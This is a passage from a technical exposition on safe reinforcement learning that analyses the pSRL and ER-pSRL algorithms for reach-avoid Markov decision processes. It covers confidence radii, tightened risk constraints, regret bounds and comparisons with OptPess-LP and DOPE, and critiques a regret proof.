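A designer who doesn't know a policy's failure probability could try to measure it by running the policy and counting failures, but this exposes the system to the risk of failure. Two European Control Conference papers from the group behind the construction address this problem. The first, *Online Learning of Safety Function for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), requires the probabilities of moving from the proxy set into U to be known in advance. With these probabilities, the designer can calculate the one-step risks κ without observing the system enter U.

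The second, *Online Model-free Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes Without Safety Violation* (2023), drops that requirement. It lets a safe policy act in the proxy set and uses the resulting data to estimate the failure probability of the policy under examination. The estimates come from *temporal-difference learning*, which corrects the value of a state after every step instead of waiting for the episode to end. When the robot moves from x to y, the method compares S(x) with a target z. This target is 1 if y is unsafe, 0 if y is in E, and the current estimate S(y) otherwise. In its standard form, the correction is

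$$S(x)\leftarrow S(x)+\alpha\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_s(a\mid x)}\,\big(z-S(x)\big),$$

where α is a small step size. The fraction, called an importance weight, compensates for the fact that the robot follows π_s and not π. An action that π takes more often than π_s receives a larger weight.

In the five-state example, suppose the learner evaluates the policy that always takes action 1, using data from the baseline with q = 0.9. It can use only one visit in ten to states 2 and 3, and it gives each usable visit a weight of 10. With q = 1 it would have no data on action 1 at all, which is one reason to leave the other actions some probability. At p = 0.01 and T_max = 1,000, the baseline takes those actions at most once in 100,000 visits to the proxy set. The method does not reduce the number of failures per observation. A hundred trials of an action with a risk of 0.8 cause 80 failures on average,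 whether they take place in a hundred episodes or in ten million. The safe policy keeps each episode within the limit only by spreading the trials over more episodes.

An estimate from finitely many episodes can lie below the true failure probability, which can make a policy look p-safe when it isn't. Without a confidence bound, a user cannot tell whether the estimate is too low, so the estimate alone cannot serve as the known s₀ that a learner needs.

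An upper bound is more useful for that purpose than an estimate. Mazumdar, Hou and Wisniewski (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes*, derive one for when the designer knows the transition probabilities only approximately. They bound the policy's failure probability over all transition probabilities within a given Wasserstein distance of a best guess. This distance measures how much probability one has to shift, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. If the true probabilities are in that set and the bound is below p, the policy qualifies as a baseline before the robot moves. Mazumdar, Bujorianu and Wisniewski (2025), in *Data-Driven Robust Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes*, propose a robust check that works from data.

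## Keeping every episode within the limit while the probabilities are being learned

The baseline policy makes the first episode safe. Before the learner may use any other policy, it has to show from its own data that the policy is also p-safe. Mazumdar and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this in 2026, called pSRL (p-safe reinforcement learning). Before each episode, pSRL solves the linear program for the best safe policy, using estimated probabilities and a risk constraint with a margin for estimation error. If the program has a solution, the robot follows the resulting policy for that episode. Otherwise it follows the baseline. Until the last part of this section, we assume that the first unsafe state ends the episode.

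### Why raw estimates are not enough

If the linear program uses the observed frequencies without the margin, it can return a policy that fails far more often than estimated. In the five-state example, the baseline takes the dangerous action in state 3 about once in 17 episodes. With probability 0.2, that single trial ends in the target, and the estimated risk of the action is then zero. The program then returns a policy that reaches state 3 as often as possible and always takes the dangerous action there. This policy fails with probability 0.736, although its estimated failure probability is zero.

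The best policy uses the whole risk allowance, so whenever the learner underestimates the risk of the dangerous action, its policy exceeds the limit. If the estimate is 0.78 instead of 0.8, the program permits 0.641 dangerous actions per episode instead of 0.625, and the failure probability is 0.513. More data makes such errors smaller but not less frequent, because the estimate is too low about half the time regardless of the number of observations.

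Mazumdar and colleagues list two more problems. First, after a few unlucky falls, every policy may have an estimated risk above p, so the program has no solution even though p-safe policies exist. Second, the learner explores too little. If the robot falls on its first trip by the short route, the estimated risk of that route is so high that at p = 0.01 the robot hardly ever tries it again, and the estimate stays wrong.

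### One episode, step by step

At the start of episode k, the learner counts how often it has taken action a in state x, written n(x, a), and how often this led to each next state y. It divides the second count by the first to get the estimate P̂(x, a, y), then sums these estimates over the unsafe states y to get the estimated one-step risk κ̂(x, a).

The learner then calculates how far each estimate could be from the truth. The *confidence radius* comes from the empirical Bernstein inequality, a bound on the error of an average that uses the variance observed in the data:

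$$\epsilon(x,a,y)=\sqrt{\frac{4\hat P(1-\hat P)L}{n(x,a)}}+\frac{14L}{3\,n(x,a)},\qquad L=\ln\frac{2|X||A|K}{\delta},$$

where P̂ stands for P̂(x, a, y), and n(x, a) is replaced by 1 if the action is untried. The first term is the usual error of order 1/√n. It vanishes when the estimate is 0 or 1, and the second term then has to cover the possibility that the data simply contain no example of a rare outcome. The sum of the radii over all next states is ε̂(x, a).

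For the five-state example with K = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, L is 19.1 and the second term is 89/n. The earlier rule for n trials without a fall gives only about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. The second term is larger partly because the bound must hold for every state, action and episode at once, and partly because the inequality is loose. An exact binomial bound for an outcome that never occurred would give about 18/n at the same confidence as the 89/n bound.

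All transition probabilities within these radii form the *confidence set*. The program chooses the policy together with probabilities P̃ from this set so that the cost is as low as possible. This is called *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. It leads the learner to try actions that might turn out well, and it makes the program more likely to have a solution.

As written, the program is no longer linear, because it multiplies the unknown visits γ(x, a) by the unknown probabilities P̃(x, a, y). The remedy is to make each product a single unknown:

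$$h(x,a,y)=\gamma(x,a)\,\tilde P(x,a,y).$$

This is the expected number of times per episode that the process moves from x to y under action a. The requirement that P̃ lie in the confidence set becomes a pair of linear inequalities,

$$(\hat P-\epsilon)\sum_z h(x,a,z)\ \le\ h(x,a,y)\ \le\ (\hat P+\epsilon)\sum_z h(x,a,z),$$

and the balance of arrivals and departures in each state is linear in h as well. The risk limit becomes the *tightened constraint*:

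$$\sum_{x,a}\gamma(x,a)\big(\hat\kappa(x,a)+3\hat\epsilon(x,a)\big)\le p,\qquad \gamma(x,a)=\sum_y h(x,a,y).$$

The objective includes an exploration bonus for actions with few observations, which affects performance but not safety.

The program is harder to solve because it has more unknowns, with 30 in the five-state example and about 640,000 on a floor with 400 squares and four commands. The learner has to solve it again before every episode. It then obtains π_k by dividing visits as before, keeps that policy fixed until the episode ends, and adds the new transitions to its counts.

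### Why the resulting policy is p-safe

Optimism alone would be dangerous because, as Bura and colleagues point out, a policy can meet the limit under the optimistic probabilities and break it under the true ones. The tightened constraint has to make up for this. Mazumdar and colleagues refer to their 2024 paper for the proof that this works, but two lemmas in the appendix of the 2026 paper are enough to reconstruct the argument.

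Write G for the left-hand side of the tightened constraint. G is the expected sum of κ̂ + 3ε̂ over an episode in which the process follows P̃. The failure probability S(π_k) is the expected sum of κ when the process follows the true P. To compare the two, replace P̃ by P at one step after another and add up the changes. The result is

$$S(\pi_k)-G=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k,\tilde P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\Big(\kappa-\hat\kappa-3\hat\epsilon+\sum_{y\ \text{ordinary}}(P-\tilde P)(y)\,S_{\pi_k}(y)\Big)\Big],$$

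where κ, κ̂, ε̂, P and P̃ all refer to the state and action at step t. Suppose the true probabilities lie in the confidence set. Then:

- κ − κ̂ is at most ε̂, because it is a sum of estimation errors for the unsafe states.
- P and P̃ are each within ε of P̂, so they differ by at most 2ε for each next state. The formula multiplies that difference by S(y), a probability and therefore at most 1, so the inner sum is at most 2ε̂.

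Together, these terms are at most 3ε̂, and the margin subtracts 3ε̂. Every term of the outer sum is therefore zero or negative, so S(π_k) ≤ G ≤ p. The argument doesn't use T_max, which matters for the baseline's safety but not for the certified policies' safety.

The factor 3 is larger than necessary, and a margin of ε̂ would be enough. This follows from a tighter calculation that is not in the paper. Probabilities add up to 1, so extra probability on some next states must come from others. If two distributions differ by ε̂ in total, and each next state has a value between 0 and 1, the average values therefore differ by at most ε̂/2. The step from P to P̂, including the error in κ̂, needs a margin of at most ε̂/2, and so does the step from P̂ to P̃.

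### One event for all episodes

The proof assumed that the true probabilities lie in the confidence set. By the first of the two lemmas, this holds for all states, actions and episodes simultaneously with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The safety theorem refers only to "the policy π_k", which leaves open whether its guarantee covers all episodes together. The lemma implies that it does, so with at least that probability, every policy the program produces is p-safe. The safety of the baseline episodes depends only on the designer's prior knowledge, not on δ.

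The number of episodes K appears in the formula for L, so the designer has to fix K in advance. Overestimating K does little harm, because a tenfold increase in K adds only 2.3 to L.

L may be slightly too small. The confidence set contains a separate bound for every next state, and the simplest way to make all the bounds hold together would put |X|² inside the logarithm instead of |X|. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* uses |X|². In the five-state example, this change would raise L from 19.1 to 20.7 and widen the radii by at most 8 per cent.

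### How long the learner stays on its baseline

The safety theorem would hold even if the program never had a solution and the robot always used its baseline policy. How soon the learner can certify any other policy depends on the size of the margins. In the five-state example, the margin 3ε̂ for action 2 in state 2 is about 2.0 after 1,000 visits. Using this action once then counts as about four times the permitted risk of 0.5, even though the action never leads directly to the unsafe state. After 10,000 visits the margin is 0.34.

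In the next table, we assume that the learner has followed the baseline with q = 0.9 so far, and that every outcome has occurred exactly as often as expected.

| State and action | Visits after 10,000 episodes | Margin | Visits after 17,000 episodes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, either action | 5,000 | 0.49 | 8,500 | 0.33 |
| 2, action 1 | 500 | 3.61 | 850 | 2.29 |
| 2, action 2 | 4,500 | 0.61 | 7,650 | 0.41 |
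| 3, action 1 | 590 | 3.13 | 1,003 | 2.00 |
| 3, action 2 | 5,310 | 0.25 | 9,027 | 0.15 |

The policy that always takes action 2 has the smallest tightened risk. It visits state 1 once per episode, state 2 in a tenth of episodes and state 3 in most of them. Under the most favourable probabilities in the confidence set, its tightened risk after 10,000 episodes is 0.75, which is above the limit p = 0.5, so the program has no solution yet. The tightened risk falls to 0.5 after about 16,600 episodes. By then the baseline, which fails with probability 0.0872, has entered unsafe states about 1,450 times, far fewer than the 8,300 entries the limit would permit over the same episodes.

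The first policy the learner certifies has a true failure probability of zero. Its tightened risk of 0.5 is all margin, and two thirds of that comes from state 1, where no action can lead straight into the unsafe state. Accidents therefore stop almost completely when the learner leaves its baseline. They return later, as the margins shrink and the program can choose the dangerous actions while staying within the limit.

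With a margin of one ε̂ instead of three, the learner would leave the baseline after about 4,300 episodes and 375 unsafe entries.

A limit of 0.5 is very loose, and the wait grows quickly as p falls. At p = 0.05, with q raised to 0.99 to match, the learner needs more than 400,000 episodes, so in a run of 100,000 it never leaves the baseline. In the warehouse the wait is impractical even if every command always has the same result, so that only the second term of the radius remains. The long route has 20 moves, each with a margin that adds up radii for 400 possible next squares. Bringing the total below p = 0.01 takes about 270 million visits to each square on the route, or about 3.4 million if the designer specifies that a move always ends on one of five squares. On a problem of realistic size, the algorithm's guarantee therefore mostly covers episodes that follow the baseline, unless the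 designer can supply much more structure than a list of states.

### The same promise for a fixed horizon

Two earlier algorithms make the same kind of promise for general safety costs over a fixed horizon of N steps. OptPess-LP comes from *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* and DOPE from Bura and colleagues. Both start from a known baseline, add a margin to the estimated safety cost, and choose the policy with the best optimistic performance among those that still meet the limit. Their margins per visit are

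$$\text{OptPess-LP: } (1+N|X|)\,\beta,\qquad \text{DOPE: } \beta_c+N\hat\epsilon .$$

Here β and β_c are confidence radii of order 1/√n. OptPess-LP uses the same β for the safety cost and for each transition probability, whereas β_c covers only the error in the estimated cost. DOPE's ε̂ is the Bernstein sum from pSRL with a slightly larger logarithm.

Both margins contain the horizon N, but pSRL's does not. In the proof, the effect of an error in the transition probabilities is proportional to how much can still go wrong afterwards. In a reach-avoid task, that is a failure probability of at most 1. A general safety cost of up to 1 per step can add up to N, so the same error can do N times as much harm. The table shows the margin for action 2 in state 2 after 10,000 visits, again with K = 100,000 and δ = 0.01. In the second column, only the horizon changes, to 20.

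| Algorithm | N = 3 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| pSRL | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DOPE | 0.42 | 2.60 |
| OptPess-LP | 0.78 | 5.13 |

Anyone who uses OptPess-LP or DOPE for a reach-avoid task can replace the factor N in the margin with 1 if only the first unsafe entry has a safety cost. The expected total cost is then the probability of entering an unsafe state, and the proof still holds.

DOPE's program also chooses optimistic transition probabilities, but its margin contains ε̂ only once for each of the N steps, which is sufficient by the argument about probabilities that add up to 1. OptPess-LP evaluates policies under the estimates P̂ themselves and gets its optimism only from a bonus on the reward. Both algorithms keep separate counts for each step of the episode, so the transition probabilities can vary from step to step. If they don't vary, separate counts spread the same data over up to N times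 as many estimates.

The algorithms also differ in when they leave the baseline. pSRL leaves it as soon as *any* policy meets the tightened constraint. OptPess-LP waits until the baseline's own tightened risk is below the midpoint between s₀ and p, which guarantees that other policies close to the baseline qualify too. This condition is much harder to meet in the five-state example, because the baseline occasionally takes the dangerous actions, which have few data and large margins. With pSRL's margins, OptPess-LP's rule would keep the learner on the baseline for more than 110,000 episodes, instead of 16,600.

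The paper bounds the number of baseline episodes by a term of order

$$\frac{N^4|X|^3|A|}{(p-s_0)^2}$$

for gaps p − s₀ below 1. This hardly grows with K, but halving the gap between the baseline's risk and the limit quadruples it. When Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP, they found that it chose the baseline for long stretches, and they blamed the size of its margins. DOPE's second source of optimism was their answer. It makes the learner more willing to explore within the limit, but DOPE, too, has to begin with a block of baseline episodes.

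An older algorithm, C-UCRL, also avoids violations during learning, but according to *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, it assumes the transition probabilities are known and learns only the costs. It is therefore of little use in a reach-avoid task, where the transition probabilities are the unknowns.

### Large state spaces

All three algorithms keep a separate count for every state and action, so they learn nothing about a square from visits to neighbouring squares. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to *linear* constrained Markov decision processes. In these, the transition probabilities and costs are linear functions of known features, such as the slope and roughness of the floor under the robot. The learner estimates a limited number of coefficients,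 and each observation improves its predictions for every state with similar features.

The algorithm satisfies the constraint in every episode, and its regret grows like √K. Its computation does not depend on the number of states. Earlier methods for linear problems either violated the constraint during learning or needed exponential computation. The two-door argument still applies, so the method needs prior knowledge of something safe. Unlike counting, it also assumes that the real floor is linear in the chosen features. If the floor is not linear in them, the confidence set may exclude the true probabilities however much data the learner has.

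### What breaks the guarantee

The confidence 1 − 2δ covers only misleading samples. It holds only if the transition probabilities stay the same for all K episodes, because the learner pools old and new data. Suppose action 2 in state 3 has led to the target 10,000 times in a row, but then starts to fail half the time. After another 100 visits and 50 failures, the estimated risk is 0.005. Adding the margin raises the risk used in the tightened constraint to 0.17, about a third of the true risk. A learner that discards old data detects such a change sooner, but its margins cannot shrink below a level set by the amount of data it keeps.

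An incomplete state has a similar effect and is harder to notice. Suppose the state omits the robot's speed, and the baseline always approaches the stairwell slowly. Turning beside the stairwell will look safe in the counts. If a new policy arrives there at full speed, the wheels slip, but the algorithm still uses the estimate from the slow approaches. The frequencies were correct for the baseline, but they depended on the policy, and the proof assumes that they don't.

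A wrong baseline does the most damage, because pSRL relies on it when the probability estimates are most uncertain. If the designer of the five-state example mistook action 1 for the safe action in states 2 and 3, the "safe" policy would fail in 73 per cent of episodes. It would also take the safe action so rarely that the program would have no solution for about 75,000 episodes, of which about 54,000 would fail. The algorithm does not compare the baseline's observed failures with p, but an operator who did would have strong evidence of the mistake after about thirty episodes, so a stopping rule based on this comparison is worth adding.

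Finally, the proof assumes that the first unsafe state ends the episode. If the episode can continue, the proof does not cover pSRL's merged policy, and the learner needs the separate policies described earlier, one for before a failure and one for after.

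## The cost of safe learning in performance

A robot that takes the long route in all K episodes keeps every safety promise, but it spends about three moves more per crossing than it has to. The *regret* adds up this kind of loss:

$$R(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V(\pi_k)-V(\pi^*)\big),$$

where V is the expected cost and π* is the best p-safe policy. No p-safe policy costs less than π*, so while the safety guarantee holds, no term is negative and good episodes cannot cancel bad ones. The robot on the long route has a regret of about 3.3K. A learner that improves has a regret that grows more slowly than K.

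### An exploration bonus to offset the margin

The tightened constraint hinders improvement. It adds a margin of 3ε̂ to the estimated risk of every action, and ε̂ is largest for the actions the robot has tried least. In the five-state example, after 17,000 episodes on the baseline, the constraint assigns a risk of 2.8 to the dangerous action in state 3, whose true risk is 0.8. The best policy takes this action in 62.5 per cent of episodes. At a risk of 2.8, a policy could take it in at most 18 per cent, even with no risk from other actions. If the program avoids such actions, the robot collects no new data on them and their margins stay wide.

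pSRL, the algorithm of Mazumdar and colleagues, counteracts this in the objective. It replaces the cost of each action by

$$\tilde c(x,a)=c(x,a)-\frac{4T_{\max}}{p-s_0}\,\hat\epsilon(x,a),$$

where s₀ is the failure probability of the baseline. In the example the fraction is about 48, so the dangerous action in state 3 has an apparent cost of about −33 instead of −0.4. This cannot make a policy unsafe, because the bonus only affects the choice among policies that already meet the tightened constraint.

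The bonus shrinks slowly. After 100,000 trials of the dangerous action, it is still 1.3, more than three times the reward of 0.4. It takes well over a million trials to fall below 0.3, the difference in reward between the dangerous action and the harmless one. In a run of 100,000 episodes, pSRL therefore chooses its policies mainly for the data they provide.

### Why the bonus is so large

The factor comes from a comparison with a mixed policy. Before each episode, the robot tosses a weighted coin, then follows π* with probability λ and the baseline otherwise. Let θ* and θ_s be the expected sums of ε̂ over an episode under these two policies. The estimated risk of an action exceeds its true risk by at most ε̂, and the constraint adds another 3ε̂, so the tightened risk of the mixture is at most

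$$(1-\lambda)(s_0+4\theta_s)+\lambda(p+4\theta^*).$$

The largest permitted λ makes this expression equal to p, which rearranges to

$$4\big[(1-\lambda)\theta_s+\lambda\theta^*\big]=(1-\lambda)(p-s_0).$$

The left-hand side is the margin required for the mixture, and the right-hand side is the risk avoided by following the baseline part of the time. Following the baseline raises the mixture's expected cost by (1−λ)(V(π_s) − V(π*)), which is at most (1−λ)T_max if all costs lie between −1 and 0. Each unit of margin therefore raises expected cost by at most T_max/(p−s₀). With a bonus of that size per unit of margin, the apparent cost of the mixture is no higher than the true cost of π*. The program minimises apparent cost over all permitted policies, so the apparent cost of its solution is also no higher than the true cost of π*. The regret proof depends on this optimism.

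Mazumdar and colleagues allow costs from −1 to 1, so the two policies can differ by as much as 2T_max, and the factor would have to double. In the five-state example, the factor is much larger than necessary, because the baseline costs only 0.165 more than the best policy, while the formula allows for a difference of 5. A designer who knows that an episode has at most three moves, each costing between −0.4 and −0.1, knows that the total cost lies between −1.2 and −0.1 and could replace T_max with 1.1. This would reduce the factor from 48 to 10.7.

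The argument also has a gap. The weight λ cannot be negative, so 4θ_s must be at most p − s₀, which means the baseline itself must fit within the limit with a margin of 4ε̂. In the example, this takes about 63,000 episodes of baseline data, but pSRL leaves its baseline after 16,600, as soon as any policy fits. Between those two points, the lemma has no valid mixture to compare with. OptPess-LP avoids this problem by staying on the baseline until the baseline's own tightened risk is well below the limit, so its long wait serves a purpose in the proof.

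Other algorithms that keep every episode safe contain the same fraction. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) uses the mixing argument for a fixed horizon and obtains N/(p−s₀). It also caps the apparent reward of any single step at 1 + √ln(N|X||A|K/δ), or about 5.4 in the five-state example, so a hardly tried action cannot look thirty times better than it could possibly be. In OptPess-LP, *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* multiplies the confidence radius by

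$$1+N|X|+\frac{4N(1+N|X|)}{p-s_0}.$$

With N = 3, this gives a bonus of about 23 for action 2 in state 2 after 10,000 visits. pSRL's bonus with T_max = 3 would be about 3.

### The regret bound in numbers

With probability at least 1 − 4δ, according to the theorem of Mazumdar and colleagues, the regret of pSRL is at most of order

$$\frac{|X|\sqrt{|A|\,T_{\max}^3\,K}}{p-s_0},$$

apart from constants and logarithms. The formula follows from the size of the bonus. For one state and action, the errors 1/√n add up to about 2√n over n visits. K episodes contain at most T_max·K visits, and the sum of the roots is largest when these are spread evenly over the |X||A| pairs of state and action, which gives √(|X||A|T_max K). Errors in the |X| transition probabilities of each pair contribute another √|X|. Multiplying by the bonus factor T_max/(p−s₀) gives the bound.

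In the five-state example with K = 100,000, the numerator is 25,000. Dividing by p − s₀ = 0.4128 raises the bound to about 60,600. No policy can lose that much. The most expensive policy, which always takes action 2, has an expected cost of −0.202 compared with −0.397 for the best, so the regret after 100,000 episodes cannot exceed 19,500. The bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 970,000 episodes. The proof also contains a second term,

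$$\frac{|X|^3|A|\,T_{\max}^4\,L}{p-s_0},$$

which the theorem omits because, apart from the logarithm L, it does not grow with K. With this term the bound becomes informative after about 57 million episodes. For a floor with 400 squares, four commands, T_max = 1,000 and a gap of 0.005, even the first term alone would need about 26 trillion crossings.

The gap p − s₀ depends on how the designer builds the baseline. If the designer can rely only on the guaranteed bound for s₀, q = 0.95 guarantees a gap of 0.25, which makes the bonus factor 80 and the regret bound 100,000. At q = 0.99 the guaranteed gap rises to 0.45, but the baseline takes the dangerous actions only once in a hundred visits to states 2 and 3, so their margins shrink more slowly. The regret bound does not reflect this slowdown.

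OptPess-LP has a regret of order

$$\frac{N^3\sqrt{|X|^3|A|K}}{p-s_0}+\frac{N^5|X|^3|A|}{(p-s_0)^2}$$

for gaps below 1. With N = 3 and K = 100,000, the first term is 327,000, and pSRL's formula with T_max = 3 gives 28,100. Part of the difference arises because OptPess-LP solves a harder problem, with transition probabilities that may change from step to step and costs that the learner also has to estimate. Mazumdar and colleagues credit DOPE with a better regret bound than the algorithms before it.

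The linear-programming methods of Efroni and colleagues, which may exceed the limit during learning, have regret of order N²√(|X|³|A|K). OptPess-LP, which is safe in every episode, has a regret bound larger by a factor of N/(p−s₀). In the example this factor is 7.3, and since the bound on average regret falls like 1/√K, OptPess-LP needs about 53 times as many episodes to bring it down to the same value. For general costs the limit can be as large as N, so the factor can be close to 1. This cannot happen in a reach-avoid task, where the gap p−s₀ is at most p and the factor is therefore at least 10,000 when p = 0.01 and N = 100.

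### Episodes on the baseline

The proof of pSRL's regret bound applies the optimism lemma to all K episodes. The lemma assumes the program has a solution, but it has none in the baseline episodes. The proof does not account for these episodes separately, so the bound omits their regret.

In the five-state example, the omission is small. The baseline loses 0.165 per episode, or about 2,700 over the first 16,600 episodes. The loss then rises to 0.195 per episode, because the first policy the learner can certify always takes action 2. At p = 0.05, a run of 100,000 episodes never leaves the baseline, so the regret grows in proportion to K throughout.

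The length of the wait depends on how far the baseline is below the limit. A policy's margin shrinks roughly as 1/√k over k episodes, so it takes on the order of 1/g² episodes to fit within a small gap g. For the baseline, this gap is p − s₀. pSRL may stop waiting sooner if another policy is much safer than the baseline, so 1/(p − s₀)² is an upper estimate of how its wait grows.

The analysis of OptPess-LP does count these episodes. It splits the regret into the loss from running the baseline, the difference between the best policy and the optimistic estimate, and the error of that estimate. The first part is at most N times the number of baseline episodes, which gives the (p−s₀)² term in the formula above. Mazumdar and colleagues could add a similar term to their theorem. For a fixed gap, the regret would still grow like √K in the long run, but for small gaps the new term would dominate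 for many episodes.

### ER-pSRL: an entropy term instead of the bonus

Mazumdar and colleagues propose a second algorithm, ER-pSRL, because the policies of the first, pSRL, change abruptly. When two corners of the linear program's feasible region have nearly the same apparent cost, a small change in the estimates can switch the solution between them. Suppose that in state 1 of the example the robot has made 10,000 tries of action 1 and 10,100 of action 2, and that everything after state 1 is equally attractive. The bonuses of the two actions differ by only 0.034, yet pSRL takes action 1 with probability 1 until action 2 has the smaller count, and then switches completely to action 2.

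ER-pSRL removes the bonus and adds an *entropy* term, which rewards the program for spreading visits over many actions. Let ξ(x, a) be the planned number of visits per episode. The program now minimises

$$\sum_{x,a}\Big[\xi\,c-\alpha\,\hat\epsilon\,H(\xi)\Big],\qquad H(\xi)=\frac{\xi}{2T_{\max}}\ln\frac{2T_{\max}}{\xi+\eta},$$

under the same constraints as before. Here ξ and ε̂ refer to the state and action in question, η is a small constant, and the weight is

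$$\alpha=\frac{8T_{\max}^2}{(p-s_0)\,\ln\frac{2T_{\max}}{T_{\max}+\eta}}.$$

Substituting α shows how close the two algorithms are. The reduction in cost per planned visit is

$$\frac{4T_{\max}}{p-s_0}\,\hat\epsilon\cdot\frac{\ln\frac{2T_{\max}}{\xi+\eta}}{\ln\frac{2T_{\max}}{T_{\max}+\eta}},$$

which is pSRL's bonus multiplied by a number that rises as the planned visits become rarer. With T_max = 5 and η = 0.1, the multiplier is 3.3 for an action planned once per episode, 4.2 for one planned in every second episode and almost 6.8 for one that the policy hardly ever takes. Each further planned visit to the same action therefore brings a smaller reward than the last, so the program mixes actions instead of putting everything on one. With the counts above, ER-pSRL takes action 1 in state 1 with probability 0.504. After another few hundred trials that figure will have moved by a percentage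 point or so.

The smoothing is proportional to ε̂, so it weakens as data accumulate. It must weaken because the best policy randomises in at most one state, and a permanent entropy term would keep the learner from reaching that policy.

Mazumdar and colleagues compared pSRL and ER-pSRL on the five-state example, averaging over five runs. Regret per episode varied strongly under pSRL but stayed fairly steady under ER-pSRL, which had lower cumulative regret throughout. Both algorithms kept the failure probability below that of the best policy, and therefore within the limit.

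The comparison does not isolate the effect of smoothing, because ER-pSRL also explores with a bonus more than three times as large. The test problem may also favour ER-pSRL. A policy that tosses a fair coin in every state is p-safe there and loses only 0.084 per episode, about half as much as the baseline, so pushing the policy towards random choices does little harm once the margins permit it. By contrast, a warehouse robot that chose its commands at random would seldom reach the dock. The experiment includes no other learning algorithm, such as DOPE, and no version of pSRL with a smaller bonus.

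### Whether entropy removes the factor 1/(p−s₀)

For ER-pSRL, Mazumdar and colleagues state a regret bound of order

$$|X|\sqrt{|A|\,T_{\max}^3\,K},$$

without the gap in the denominator. They conclude that the algorithm keeps its performance even when the baseline's risk is close to the limit, and that its regret bound improves on the state of the art. In the five-state example, the new bound would become informative after about 165,000 episodes instead of 970,000.

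The proof does not support the improvement. Its last step has to bound

$$\frac{\alpha}{2T_{\max}}\ln\frac{2T_{\max}}{\eta}\;\sum_{k}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\Big[\sum_t\hat\epsilon(X_t,A_t)\Big].$$

The expected sum of the errors is of order |X|√(|A|T_max K). The proof then drops α as if it were a constant, although α contains T_max²/(p−s₀). Keeping α gives |X|√(|A|T_max³K)/(p−s₀), the same as for pSRL but with a larger constant. The proof also leaves out the baseline episodes. Entropy cannot reduce the number of these episodes, because both algorithms have the same constraints and so, on the same data, the program becomes solvable at the same time.

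The earlier example with a slow, safe door and an unknown door shows that a better proof would not help either. Suppose the safe door has cost 1, the unknown door has cost 0, and the robot can get from the stairwell to the dock in one more move. This task has three states, two actions and T_max = 2. The baseline always uses the safe door and has no risk, so the gap is p. As before, until the learner has tried the unknown door once, it may take that door with probability at most p.

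Let p = 1/K. With K = 100,000, a learner that uses its full allowance still has a 37 per cent chance of never trying the unknown door. If its safety guarantee may fail with probability 2 per cent, that chance is still at least 35 per cent. If the robot never tries the door and the door is harmless, it loses almost one unit per episode, or nearly 100,000 in total. The bound for ER-pSRL is 3,800 before constants and logarithms, and it should hold with probability 96 per cent at δ = 0.01. If the run is 100 times longer and p is again 1/K, the loss grows by a factor of 100 but the bound grows only by a factor of 10, apart from logarithms. The loss therefore exceeds the bound for large enough K, whatever the constant. So no learner with this safety guarantee can have a regret bound of order √K that does not depend on the gap.

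### How much loss is unavoidable

Regret of order √K is unavoidable even without a safety limit. If two commands differ in expected cost by d, and costs vary by about 1 between episodes, the learner needs about 1/d² episodes to identify the one with the lower expected cost. When d = 1/√K, it cannot do this reliably within K episodes, and choosing the wrong command half the time adds about √K/2 to its regret.

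The safety limit adds to this when the learner has to prove that a good route is safe enough. Suppose a slow route has a known risk of s₀ and a fast one saves one move. The fast route's risk is exactly p, so the best policy always takes it, but the learner doesn't know this. After k trials, the observed falls cannot exclude a risk of p + e, where e is about √(p/k). To be safe in that case too, the learner may take the fast route with probability at most

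$$\frac{p-s_0}{p-s_0+e},$$

and so it loses at least e/(p−s₀+e) moves per episode. For roughly the first p/(p−s₀)² episodes, e is larger than the gap and the learner loses more than half a move each time. After that the losses add up to a total of order √(pK)/(p−s₀). The table gives the sum for p = 0.01 and K = 100,000. It allows for an error of only one standard deviation, so a learner with a high confidence level loses more.

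| Risk of the slow route | Gap p − s₀ | Moves lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | about 5,600 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | about 10,300 |
| 0.009 | 0.001 | about 34,600 |

The calculation reproduces both kinds of term in OptPess-LP's bound, one with √K divided by the gap and one with the square of the gap in the denominator. A safer starting policy is therefore worth having even if it performs slightly worse, because the learner needs less time to certify a better one.

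The gap does not matter when avoiding failure is the objective instead of a constraint. An operator who only wants the fewest failures can let the learner minimise S(π) under the most favourable probabilities in the confidence set, without a margin, a bonus or a baseline. The regret is then the expected number of failures beyond those of the safest policy. An error in the transition probabilities can change a failure probability by at most 1 instead of T_max, so the same calculation as for pSRL gives a bound of order |X|√(|A|T_max K), or 5,000 extra failures in 100,000 episodes of the five-state example. This approach does not limit the risk of any single episode, and early episodes can be very dangerous.

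*Temporal logic*, a formal language for requirements on the order of events, extends this to longer tasks. For example, a robot may have to pick up a parcel, then take it to the dock, and never enter the stairwell on the way. If a finite run can fulfil the requirement, the designer can turn it into a reach-avoid task by adding a variable to the state that records the robot's progress. In the parcel example, this variable has two values before the task ends, which roughly doubles the number of states and, if T_max stays the same, the regret bound.

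## Learning by gradient steps instead of counts

pSRL and its relatives certify a policy only after many visits to the states it passes through. A system with continuous measurements never collects them. The race car of Vignola and colleagues practically never receives the same 45 measurements twice, so each of its counts stays at 0 or 1. At a count of 1, pSRL's confidence radius in the five-state example is at least 89, which is useless as a bound on the error of a probability. Kitamura and colleagues get around this only where the transition probabilities are linear in known features.

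The alternative is to stop estimating transition probabilities and adjust the policy itself. A *parameterised policy* is a fixed formula with adjustable numbers θ. For a finite set of commands, a common choice is the softmax

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid x)=\frac{\exp f_\theta(x,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp f_\theta(x,a')},$$

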